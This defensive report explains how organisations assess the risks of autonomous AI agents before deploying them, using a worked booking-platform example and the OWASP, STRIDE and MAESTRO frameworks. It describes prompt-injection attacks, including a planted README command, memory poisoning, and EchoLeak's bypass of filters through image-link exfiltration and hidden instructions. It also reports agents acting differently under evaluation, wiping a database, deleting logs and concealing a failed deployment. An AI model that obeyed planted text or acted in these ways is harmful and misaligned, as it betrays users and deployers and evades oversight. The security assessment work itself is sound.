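# Assessing the risks of autonomous AI agents before an organisation deploys them

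## What is assessed before an AI agent is deployed

A pre-deployment risk assessment of an AI agent is a structured examination of what could go wrong once an organisation lets the agent act on its systems. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software and run office workflows. Assessors list the ways the agent could cause harm, whether through an attack or on its own. They estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and compare the result with the risk the organisation is willing to take. Most of their methods come from information security and general risk management, where they were usually used to assess programs with fixed rules or people with job descriptions.

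### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the common features as some ability to plan, decide and act independently over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

An agent of this kind has five main parts. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The instructions set out the agent's role and limits in writing. The tools are functions the agent can call, such as a database query or an email sender. The memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. The harness is the surrounding software that feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. IMDA's list of components includes access controls, guardrails, human approvals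 and logging, which the harness largely handles, though IMDA does not use the word "harness".

Suppose an online retailer builds an agent to handle refunds through a chat window. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The harness combines the instructions, her message and any notes in memory into one block of text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model returns text requesting a tool call to look up her order. The harness checks that the agent may query the order database, runs the query and adds the result to the context. The model then requests the courier's tracking page, and after that a refund of £30. The harness checks and runs each request, then sends the longer context back to the model, until the model returns a closing message to the customer.

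In this loop the model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions in the payment system. An assessor therefore has to check whether each limit is set in the model's instructions or in the payment system. The model will usually follow an instruction never to refund more than £100, but the same limit in the payment system stops every larger refund, whatever text the model produces.

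An AI agent acts by itself, as scripted automation does, but its model works out the steps as it goes. A programmer writes every branch of a script beforehand, such as giving a refund if the order is under thirty days old and costs less than £50. An assessor can read those rules and work out what the script will do with any order. A chatbot may use the same model as an agent, but its output goes to a person, who can throw away a bad draft.

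IMDA divides this difference into action-space, the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy, the degree to which the agent can decide how to act. The two can vary separately. A coding agent that can search and read every file at will but cannot change any has wide autonomy and a small action-space. Another might be able to modify files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at each step. Most business systems mix fixed rules with some autonomy, and IMDA points out that a fully scripted workflow suits some tasks better. The assessment can therefore end with the finding that the retailer needs a script rather than an agent.

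### Basic vocabulary

A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the refund agent, these points include the chat window and the courier's page. They also include any free-text field in the order database, because text a customer typed there can end up in the model's context.

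A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Text from the courier's page crosses one when the harness places it next to the retailer's instructions. In ordinary software a programmer can keep data and commands apart at this boundary, but an LLM receives both as one run of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if a customer types into the chat that head office has approved refunds on all his past orders and the agent must now pay them. It is indirect if the text is in material the agent reads while working, such as a line planted on the tracking page, in which case the customer may be entirely honest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies,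 gives the example of an agent that monitors email and downloads malware because it follows instructions in a phishing message.

A threat source is a person, group or condition that could cause harm. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sorts threat sources into hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment and software under the organisation's control, and disasters or accidents beyond its control. Different sources can cause the same event. A wrong refund, for example, could result from a fraudster, an employee who entered a wrong price or a database that returned an old record. It could also result from the model misreading an honest request, which does not fit neatly into any of these categories. That case involves no attack or human error, and although software failure is the closest category, every component may be working as designed.

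Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The refund agent needs to read one customer's orders during one conversation, but it does not need the full customer list or the ability to change prices. Blast radius is how much damage can result if one component fails or is taken over. If the refund tool accepts any amount, one successful injection could empty the account the retailer uses to pay refunds. A limit in the payment system of £100 per refund and 200 refunds a day would cap the direct loss at £20,000 a day.

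Inherent risk is the risk before controls are applied, and residual risk is what remains after them. Without a cap, the retailer's inherent risk includes losing the whole account. With the cap, the residual risk is a loss of up to £20,000 for each day that nobody notices. The cap doesn't make an injection less likely or reduce other harms, such as a leak of customer data. A filter that catches some hostile text would make an injection less likely but wouldn't change the worst case.

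### The usual order of a risk assessment

Two documents set out the steps of a risk assessment in an order that most assessors will recognise. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, covers any type of risk in any organisation. NIST wrote its guide, SP 800-30, for information security in US federal agencies. The two divide the work differently, but their steps correspond fairly well.

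| Stage | ISO 31000 | NIST SP 800-30 | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Scope, context and criteria | Prepare: purpose, scope, assumptions, information sources, risk model | Which systems and accounts are in scope, and what loss is tolerable |
| Identification | Risk identification | Threat sources and events; vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions | Planted text on a tracking page triggers a refund |
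| Analysis | Risk analysis | Likelihood, impact, and risk as a combination of them | How often this could work, and what it would cost |
| Evaluation | Risk evaluation | Comparison with risk tolerance, in the separate response stage | Whether a possible £20,000 a day is acceptable |
| Treatment | Risk treatment | Response: accept, avoid, mitigate, share or transfer the risk | A lower cap, or no access to outside pages |

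The organisation sets its criteria first because a team that sets its limit after seeing the results can always find one that its project meets. The criteria depend on the organisation's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take to achieve its aims. ISO's process also includes consultation, monitoring and record-keeping alongside the other work. NIST divides the assessment into four steps (prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain), the last of which keeps the findings up to date while the system is in use.

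NIST bases likelihood on the chance that a threat event begins within a stated period, such as the next year, and the chance that the event, once begun, does harm. For the refund agent, the retailer can treat the first as nearly certain, since anyone can type into the chat window, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the second. NIST judges the likelihood of attacks by the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. For accidents, it uses historical evidence and other data, but a new agent has little history of its own. Even for conventional systems, NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements.

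### Assumptions that an agent strains

Assessors of ordinary software can usually expect a version that handles an input correctly today to handle it correctly next week. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on identical prompts because of chance in the model's output, differences in the context or changes in its surroundings. A passed test therefore shows only one of the agent's possible behaviours. The agencies add that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, in which case even a long run of passes could mislead. NIST holds that every assessment is valid only for a limited time, such as until a product's next release. That is too late for an agent, because a new entry in memory or a changed web page can change its behaviour without a new release.

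The older method also relies on knowing a system's functions. A payroll program has a specification that an assessor can go through function by function. An agent has a list of tools, but the list does not show what the agent will do with them. Ten tools allow 100,000 different sequences of five calls, not counting the different inputs each call can take. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody foresaw and so turn a small error into a large one. Even a very short list can allow many actions. IMDA describes computer-use agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, so they can take any action a person could take there.

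Many controls also assume that a human performs each action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. A human administrator might have asked why someone wanted the logs deleted. The organisation probably relied on that check without recording it as a control, and loses it when an agent takes over the task. Agents are also harder to supervise because they can work faster than people can monitor them.

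### Who asks for these assessments

Two sets of government guidance from 2026 advise organisations to assess agents before deploying them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance on 1 May with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for people who design, develop, deploy or operate agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The guidance consists of recommendations, and its disclaimer says that the material is general and not legal advice, and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a slightly reworded edition dated 21 July.

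Singapore's framework is also voluntary. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), reports the launch of the first version in Davos on 22 January. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and IMDA expects to keep revising it. The later discussion of risk appetite covers how the framework helps an organisation set limits.

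The older documents are no more binding on private companies. Organisations outside government may use the NIST guide voluntarily. ISO 31000 contains only guidelines, so no one can be certified to it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has a third edition at the committee-draft stage.

The six agencies firmly hold that organisations should handle the security of agents within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than set up a separate discipline for it. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats, so established practices such as access management, monitoring and incident response still apply. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then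 compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. This scenario supports their argument because excessive access is a long-standing security problem, and least privilege is an established remedy for it.

The likelihood of a risk is harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a payroll program. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that standards for agents are immature, that existing evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions, and that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. An organisation can still follow the usual risk management steps, from establishing the context to treating the risks, but it will have weaker evidence for the analysis step.

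## Mapping what an agent can read, change and reach

An assessor can find out what an agent has access to far more reliably than how it will behave. Configuration files and account settings list its tools, credentials and connections, and the assessor can check them before the agent runs. The assessment therefore begins with a map of the agent and the systems around it. Every attack or accident passes through those systems, so an assessor who leaves out a connection will probably miss a risk.

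### The booking-platform deployment

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) describes a deployment small enough to map in full. A solo developer runs an online booking platform for other businesses and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, on a workstation. The developer sends it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, for example to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors or deploy a fix to the staging server, where developers try out changes. An email plugin lets the agent read and answer customers' support messages. OpenClaw uses Anthropic's Claude as its model and calls it over the internet.

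The agent has a shell tool called exec, which runs command-line commands. It also has a browser, tools for reading and editing files, a message tool that writes to any connected channel, and a search tool for its long-term memory. Its workspace folder contains the product's source code, the deployment scripts and a settings file with API keys and the credentials for the live production database that customers use. The developer is hypothetical, but Van hamme and colleagues based the deployment on OpenClaw's documented capabilities and default settings. They use this example to demonstrate MATRA, their method for tracing a business harm back to its possible causes.

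### Listing the assets

The first step is to list the assets, meaning anything whose theft, corruption or loss would do harm. Van hamme and colleagues identify seven, and for each they consider confidentiality (could the wrong person see it?), integrity (could someone alter or misuse it?) and availability (could it stop working?).

| Asset | What it includes | Harms they consider |
|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Keys for Claude and other outside services | Theft |
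| Messaging accounts | Telegram and support email | Unauthorised messages to customers or contacts |
| Workspace files | Source code, scripts, settings file | Leaks and tampering |
| Conversation history and memory | Records the agent consults later | Planted entries |
| The agentic application | OpenClaw and its own settings | Weakened security settings, outage |
| Production database | Customer details, bookings, invoices | Theft, corruption, outage |
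| End users | The people who use the platform | Phishing through messages the agent sends |

The end users are on the list, even though the developer doesn't own them, because the agent writes to them from an address they trust. An attacker who controls the agent could use that address to ask for their passwords. The database needs the most care because a fault that starts with the agent would spread through it to the web application, the payment software and the reporting dashboard, which all depend on it.

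Van hamme and colleagues treat confidentiality as not applicable to the messaging accounts and the memory. Another assessor could reasonably disagree, because a support mailbox contains whatever customers have written to it, and the memory may contain details the agent noted from those messages. Copies of sensitive data are easy to overlook when the list has an entry only for the original.

### Drawing the data flow diagram

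A data flow diagram shows where data comes from, which programs handle it and where it is stored. By convention, a box stands for an outside person or system, a circle for a running program, a pair of parallel lines for a data store and an arrow for data moving between them. The assessor usually draws trust boundaries as dashed lines across the arrows.

The simplest way to draw the diagram is to follow a single request. Suppose the developer asks over Telegram why a certain customer is getting errors. The message goes to the gateway, OpenClaw's central program, which sends it to Claude along with the rest of the context. Claude returns a request to look up the customer. The gateway passes this to the tool engine, which runs commands, and the tool engine queries the database. The gateway then sends the customer's record to Claude and returns Claude's answer over Telegram. The diagram therefore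 needs an arrow that carries customer data to Anthropic during normal operation, even though the tool list doesn't show one.

A trust boundary goes wherever control passes to someone else. On this diagram, one separates the gateway from people who send email, and another separates the browser from the pages it opens. The workstation's connections to Anthropic and to the production database also cross trust boundaries. Telegram belongs on the untrusted side unless the developer has restricted who may message the agent. The developer thinks of Telegram as a private line to the agent, but Van hamme and colleagues point out that outsiders can reach it as well as email.

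### What comes in, what stays and what goes out

After drawing the diagram, the assessor lists every channel through which text can reach the model and who can write to each. For example, anyone can email customer support. The assessor lists attachments separately because an attacker can hide instructions in HTML comments or zero-width characters, which a human reader would not see. The agent also reads web pages, workspace files and the output of every command it runs, which can include database text that a customer typed weeks earlier.

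The next list covers the places where text persists, which in this deployment are the memory, the conversation history, the workspace, the mailbox and the database. Many company agents also have a retrieval store, an indexed collection of documents from which the harness picks passages to add to the context. An instruction planted in any of these places can take effect in a later session, even after the original email or web page has gone. The assessor should therefore note which of them the agent can write to as well as read.

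Listing effects rather than tools helps to map what an agent can change. OpenClaw has no tool specifically for the production database, but the agent reaches it by running psql, a command-line database program, through exec. Exec can also delete files or deploy code. The agent can send messages, edit files, submit web forms and write to memory. It may even be able to change OpenClaw's settings, including those meant to restrict the agent.

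The last list contains the routes by which data can leave. Through exec, the agent can run curl, a program that sends data to any web address. It can also send an email or put data into the address of a web page it requests. An ordinary Telegram reply can also leak data if it contains an image link with customer data in its address. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to whoever controls that address. A normal link does the same, but only if the developer clicks it.

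### What the container covers

OpenClaw can run some of its tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings. This option is off by default. When it is on, only the tool engine runs inside the container. The gateway, the message tool and the browser run outside it, so the container doesn't isolate them.

| Route | Where it runs | Effect of a container with no network |
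|---|---|---|
| Shell commands such as curl | Inside the container | Blocked |
| Email through the message tool | On the workstation, outside the container | None |
| Web requests through the browser | On the workstation, outside the container | None |
| Image link in a Telegram reply | Gateway and Telegram app | None |

An attacker who loses curl can therefore still have the agent email the customer list. The container doesn't protect the database from bad queries either, because, as Van hamme and colleagues note, the database has to remain accessible for the tool to work. They leave open how to provide that access. A container with no network at all would cut psql off from a database elsewhere, so the developer would have to open some route out of it, and the map should show that route exactly. A developer in a hurry might restore the container's whole network connection instead of allowing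 only the database connection, and curl would then work again too.

### Whose identity each action uses

The assessor then records the credentials behind each action, because they determine what the agent can do in other systems. The agent's replies reach customers as messages from the developer, and it changes bookings as whichever database user the credentials in the settings file belong to. If the web application uses the same credentials, the database log cannot distinguish the agent's changes from the application's. With the container off, shell commands run directly on the workstation, probably under the developer's account, so the agent may be able to read files far outside its workspace.

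OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. A customer who writes to the support mailbox has no right to see other customers' bookings, but the agent that reads the email does. If the email persuades the agent to look them up, the database will accept the query because both the query and the user are valid.

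In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security company Concentric AI, recommends giving agents their own identities and logging every tool call. On the booking platform, the agent would have its own database user, with access only to the tables it needs. The developer could then tell the agent's changes from the web application's, and could shut the agent out without taking the platform down. Shashanka also argues that an agent can leak only the files it can read. Concentric AI has a commercial interest in this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

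### The harness and other people's tools

The map should show the agent's harness, which here consists of the gateway and the tool engine, as well as its model. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in July 2026 that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to an agent's capability as the model inside it, citing results from cyber security benchmarks such as CyberGym. A new version of the harness could therefore make an agent more capable while the model stays the same, so the map should give the version and settings of both.

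In September 2026 the agency published guidance on the harness alone. Its *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* describes the harness as influencing security, governance and operational risk. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the agency urges organisations to use harness controls. If no model can reliably refuse a planted instruction, the harness is the obvious place to stop the resulting tool call. This works only if the agent cannot alter the harness. Van hamme and colleagues' list of harms includes a change to OpenClaw's configuration that weakens its security controls, so the assessor should check whether the agent's file tools or shell can reach the configuration files.

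People unknown to the organisation may also have written part of the harness. The booking platform's email plugin is a community extension, so someone other than OpenClaw's main developers may have written it and may update it at any time. Larger organisations often connect agents to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer functions such as searching a calendar or issuing an invoice. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

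A tool server run by another company adds several entries to the map. The harness places the server's description of each tool in the model's context, so the company can put text in front of the model before anyone uses the tool. When the model calls a tool, the server receives whatever data the call includes, and the text it returns also enters the context. The server may also hold credentials for the calendar or the invoicing account, which a break-in there would expose even if the agent worked perfectly.

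*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes providers of tools and harnesses from model developers and from the organisations that deploy agents. An assessor can make the same distinction by writing the responsible party next to each component. For the booking platform, these would be Anthropic for the model, the OpenClaw project for the gateway, the plugin's author for the email connection and the developer for everything else. If nobody knows who maintains a component, that counts as a finding.

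### Finding agents that nobody registered

An organisation can map only the agents it knows about. An employee of a larger company could use a personal API key to run a copy of the booking developer's setup on a work laptop, and the security team might never hear of it. Security staff call AI tools used without the organisation's approval "shadow AI".

Such an agent still leaves traces. OpenClaw keeps its files in a folder with a recognisable name, so software that scans company laptops can look for it. Each call to Claude appears in network logs as a connection to Anthropic. The email plugin needs access to a mailbox, and many mail systems let an administrator see which outside applications have that access. Database logs may show queries from a laptop at three in the morning. Someone also pays for the model, so there may be an expense claim.

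No single search will find every agent. It is hard to tell from network logs whether traffic comes from an agent or from an employee using an ordinary chatbot, and an agent that runs on a supplier's servers won't appear in the logs at all. Suppliers can also add agents to software the organisation already uses, so someone has to check that software's settings after updates. Asking staff may reveal more agents than any scan, provided they don't expect to be punished for answering.

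The organisation can also start from an asset and look for the agents that use it. If it changes the production database's password and gives the new one only to registered systems, any unregistered agent that relied on the old one will stop working, and its owner will probably get in touch. The change could also break an old program that everyone had forgotten, so it needs a planned date and a rollback plan.

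Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to settle before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Someone has to answer these questions for each agent the organisation finds. If nobody can answer them for an agent that is already running, the safest course is to revoke its credentials until somebody does.

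### Two quick tests for dangerous combinations

Two tests from 2025 help an assessor find the most dangerous combinations on a finished map. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison published the first in June. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data. This kind of theft requires all three, because the attacker's instructions reach the agent through the untrusted content, and the agent must then be able to read the private data and send it out.

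The second test, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), followed in October and credits Willison's as an inspiration. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter data or settings, for example) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously, and requires at least human approval or another reliable check. Meta's third property, C, is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as leaking data. An agent that reads a hostile web page and then deletes bookings would have property C even if it couldn't send any data out.

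The booking-platform agent fails both tests. It reads email from strangers, and it can query the customer database, send messages and change records. Turning on the container doesn't change this, because the agent can still use email. Under Meta's rule the agent needs supervision, but here it runs its tool calls without anyone's approval.

Meta shows how to remove each property in turn from a hypothetical email assistant, and the same changes would limit the booking platform's agent in different ways. Without A, the agent would read email only from trusted senders, which defeats the purpose of customer support. Without B, it could answer general questions but could not look up a customer's booking. Restricting C is probably the best choice, with the agent drafting replies and database changes and the developer approving each one. The developer would also have to deal with image links, which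 can leak data from a Telegram reply before anyone approves it. A possible remedy is the rule in Meta's travel assistant example, which lets the agent visit only web addresses from trusted sources and never ones it has constructed itself.

Another option is to split the work into sessions, each with two of the properties. Meta's rule allows this because a new session starts with a fresh context. But if a session that reads customer email can write to OpenClaw's memory, an attacker's text can reach a later session that has database access and reads the same memory. The developer would have to separate the memories too.

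### What the tests cannot detect

Both tests are about attacks, so they don't detect the risk of accidents. Suppose the developer cuts off email and web access, leaving an agent with only B and C, and asks it to cancel old unpaid bookings. If its query leaves out the condition about payment, it cancels old paid bookings too. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* says that an AI agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds, and mentions no attacker. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges.

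Willison's test and Meta's rule can also miss some attacks. Van hamme and colleagues describe a web page with a hidden instruction that makes the agent run a query pairing every booking with every other booking. With 50,000 bookings, the result would have 2.5 billion rows, and producing it could take the platform down. The query steals nothing, so Willison's test doesn't cover it. It also changes no records and sends nothing out, so an agent with only A and B could run it and still satisfy a literal reading of Meta's rule. Neither test measures how much data an agent can read, so an agent that can read one customer's record gets the same result as one that can read them all.

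Meta's original diagram made the rule look stronger than it is. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary from the following week, describes a diagram that labels every overlap between two properties "Safe". But Meta says in its own text that designs which satisfy the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but not enough, and objects that human approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it. It recommends threat modelling instead, starting with an inventory and a map of the workflow.

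The tests remain in use as a first check. In 2026 Willison was still filing new posts under the "lethal trifecta" label, including one on OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, announced that July. Meta intended its rule to last only until research made it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, which may never happen if the Australian Signals Directorate is right that prompt injection cannot be fixed. An assessor can apply either test in a few minutes and reject a bad design early, but a design that passes still needs a search for specific attacks and accidents along each path on the map.

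## Finding the ways an agent can be attacked

Threat modelling is the search for ways a system could be attacked, done before anyone attacks it. The assessor follows each path on the map and works out where an attacker could get in, what the attack would make the agent do and what harm would result. It helps to know the common types of attack first, because a single attack can combine several of them.

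### Common types of attack

Indirect prompt injection requires very little access, since the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a user asking a coding assistant to find and set up a popular Python project. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file that tells any AI to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file, follows the line as if the user had written it, and runs the program through its shell tool. This puts the attacker's software on the user's computer, even though the attacker never used the assistant.

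An attacker poisons an agent's memory by getting it to save false information or hidden instructions. On the booking platform, someone could write to customer support that the business has changed banks, and give a new account number. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may put the attacker's account number on invoices weeks later. To undo the damage, the developer has to find the false entry among the true ones.

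A person may install a malicious tool, or the agent may select one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of "squatting", in which attackers give their tools names similar to those of legitimate ones. They add that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker may get a tool used more just by describing it better. Like any outside tool server, the tool can then collect data and return instructions, but it may work properly at first. Dehghantanha mentions a calculator plugin that misuses the agent's privileges only after certain prompts, which a short trial would probably not reveal.

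Agents identify themselves to other services with secret keys or tokens, and an attacker who steals these may not need the agent. According to the agencies, attackers can steal them when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. If the booking platform's production database accepts outside connections, anyone who obtains the developer's settings file can query it from their own computer. Neither the agent's instructions nor the developer's approval of tool calls will stop them. The database log will show a familiar user, which makes the theft harder to notice.

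A confused deputy is a trusted program with high privileges that someone with low privileges uses to do what they could not do directly. The agencies' patching agent, which deleted firewall logs for an insider, is an example. The attack needed no hidden text or stolen password, and it destroyed evidence that could have revealed a break-in. A filter for hostile instructions would have trouble catching a request to clean up the logs, because an administrator might make the same request for legitimate reasons. The harness therefore has to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

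An agent's permissions also have to be checked at every action. The agencies describe a customer support agent that receives its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. If an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check for each request.

When agents work together, an attacker may be able to forge messages between them. Suppose the booking developer adds a second agent that issues refunds whenever the support agent asks. If the refund agent accepts any message labelled as coming from the support agent, an attacker who can reach the connection between them can request a refund. The attacker could also record a genuine request and send it ten more times. The agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other cryptographically, which would stop a forged message but not a refund request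 that the real support agent sends because of an injected email.

### EchoLeak, an attack in several steps

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which began with one email to an employee. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made Copilot add sensitive data to a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

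The attack had to get past four obstacles.

| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a business request to the employee |
| A filter that removes external links from answers | The answer gave the address in a separate reference line, a format the filter missed |
| The need for the employee to click | The address belonged to an image, which the browser loads by itself |
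| A browser rule that blocks images from unapproved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the address for the attacker |

The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Data could get out because of how the browser displayed Copilot's answers. A review of Copilot's tools might well have missed this route, since Copilot could not send email on its own.

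Part of this route was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but about six months later Aim Security had a similar attack that required no click. An assessor who reads about a past flaw should therefore check whether the fix closed the whole route or only stopped one version of the attack.

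Researchers showed that EchoLeak could be used to steal data from a widely used product, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

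*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with invisible instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the supplier's servers, so the customer's monitoring of its own browsers and laptops could miss it completely. A map of an agent that runs on a supplier's servers needs to include the routes out of those servers, even though the customer cannot monitor them.

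### Searching by catalogue

The assessor can compare the map with a catalogue of known problems. One such catalogue is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. More than 100 researchers, practitioners, technology companies and user organisations contributed to it (OWASP, 2025). Nearly every problem it lists could arise on the booking platform.

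| OWASP entry | On the booking platform |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A support email gives the agent a new task |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Planted text makes the agent delete bookings through exec |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses the developer's access to serve a customer's request |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The email plugin receives a hostile update |
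| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from a web page |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account number enters the memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | None while there is only one agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A wrong database entry spreads to the payment software |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | The developer approves a harmful change because the agent's explanation sounds convincing |
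| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals a failed deployment |

An attack's inclusion in the OWASP list is weak evidence that it is common. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that these "are not theoretical risks", but their launch post names an example for only six of the ten. One of those examples, EchoLeak, has no known victims. The assessor can use the list to decide which attacks to look for, but needs other evidence to estimate how likely each one is.

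MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend it alongside OWASP's work for threat modelling. Dehghantanha reports that one technique in ATLAS is a prompt that makes a model reproduce the prompt itself, so that the attacker's instructions return in later sessions. On the booking platform, such a prompt could tell the agent to write the instruction back into memory each time it runs, so deleting one entry would not get rid of it. OWASP's entry on memory poisoning would lead an assessor to check what enters the memory. This technique is a reason to also check whether the agent's own output can become its input.

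The agencies' five categories are broader. Privilege risks come from too much access or from misuse of the agent's identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as an outdated list of permitted commands. Behaviour risks cover unexpected or manipulated actions. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace why something happened.

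These categories overlap. The agencies put the patching agent under behaviour, but it could also reasonably go under privilege, where they define the confused deputy and illustrate it with the procurement agent. The overlap does little harm if a team uses the categories to prompt discussion, but if an organisation counts its risks by category, the totals will depend partly on who classified them.

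The assessor records the results in a risk register, the organisation's list of identified risks, each with an owner, a rating and its controls. For the booking platform, an entry based on OWASP's list might describe one risk like this:

One example of agent goal hijack (ASI01) is a support email with hidden instructions that replace the agent's task and make it send other customers' records to the attacker.

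The same attack could also fit two other labels. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, ASI02 includes the misuse of legitimate tools because of poisoned inputs, and ASI03 includes the leaking of inherited access. A team should choose one main label for each attack to avoid counting it three times.

A standard label also helps an organisation deal with auditors. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OWASP published a table linking its ten entries to AIUC-1, a standard auditors use to certify agents. The table identified eight gaps in the standard. OWASP cautions that a link shows that a requirement is relevant to a risk, not that it is sufficient, so a company could pass an audit on every linked requirement and still be open to the attack.

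### Searching by layer

Microsoft's STRIDE, a much older aid to threat modelling, is named after the initials of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The assessor usually considers each kind of threat for each of a system's components and trust boundaries.

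Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a useful start but does not cover enough for agents. He objects that it has no specific category for poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool a model, and that it handles unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents poorly. STRIDE's categories already cover some of these threats under other names. Poisoning data is a form of tampering, and the confused deputy is a form of elevation of privilege. But nothing in STRIDE reminds an assessor that an agent may follow instructions in an email, and it has no natural category for harm an agent causes without an attacker.

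Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025.

| Layer | On the booking platform | A threat from Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Agent ecosystem | Customers and the services the agent deals with | Manipulation of the agent's goals |
| 6 Security and compliance | Security controls across all the other layers | Evasion of AI security tools |
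| 5 Evaluation and observability | Logs and tests | False data that hides an attack |
| 4 Deployment and infrastructure | Workstation and container | Malicious code in a container image |
| 3 Agent frameworks | OpenClaw and its email plugin | A compromised component |
| 2 Data operations | Production database and memory | Theft or tampering |
| 1 Foundation models | Claude | A hidden trigger in the model |

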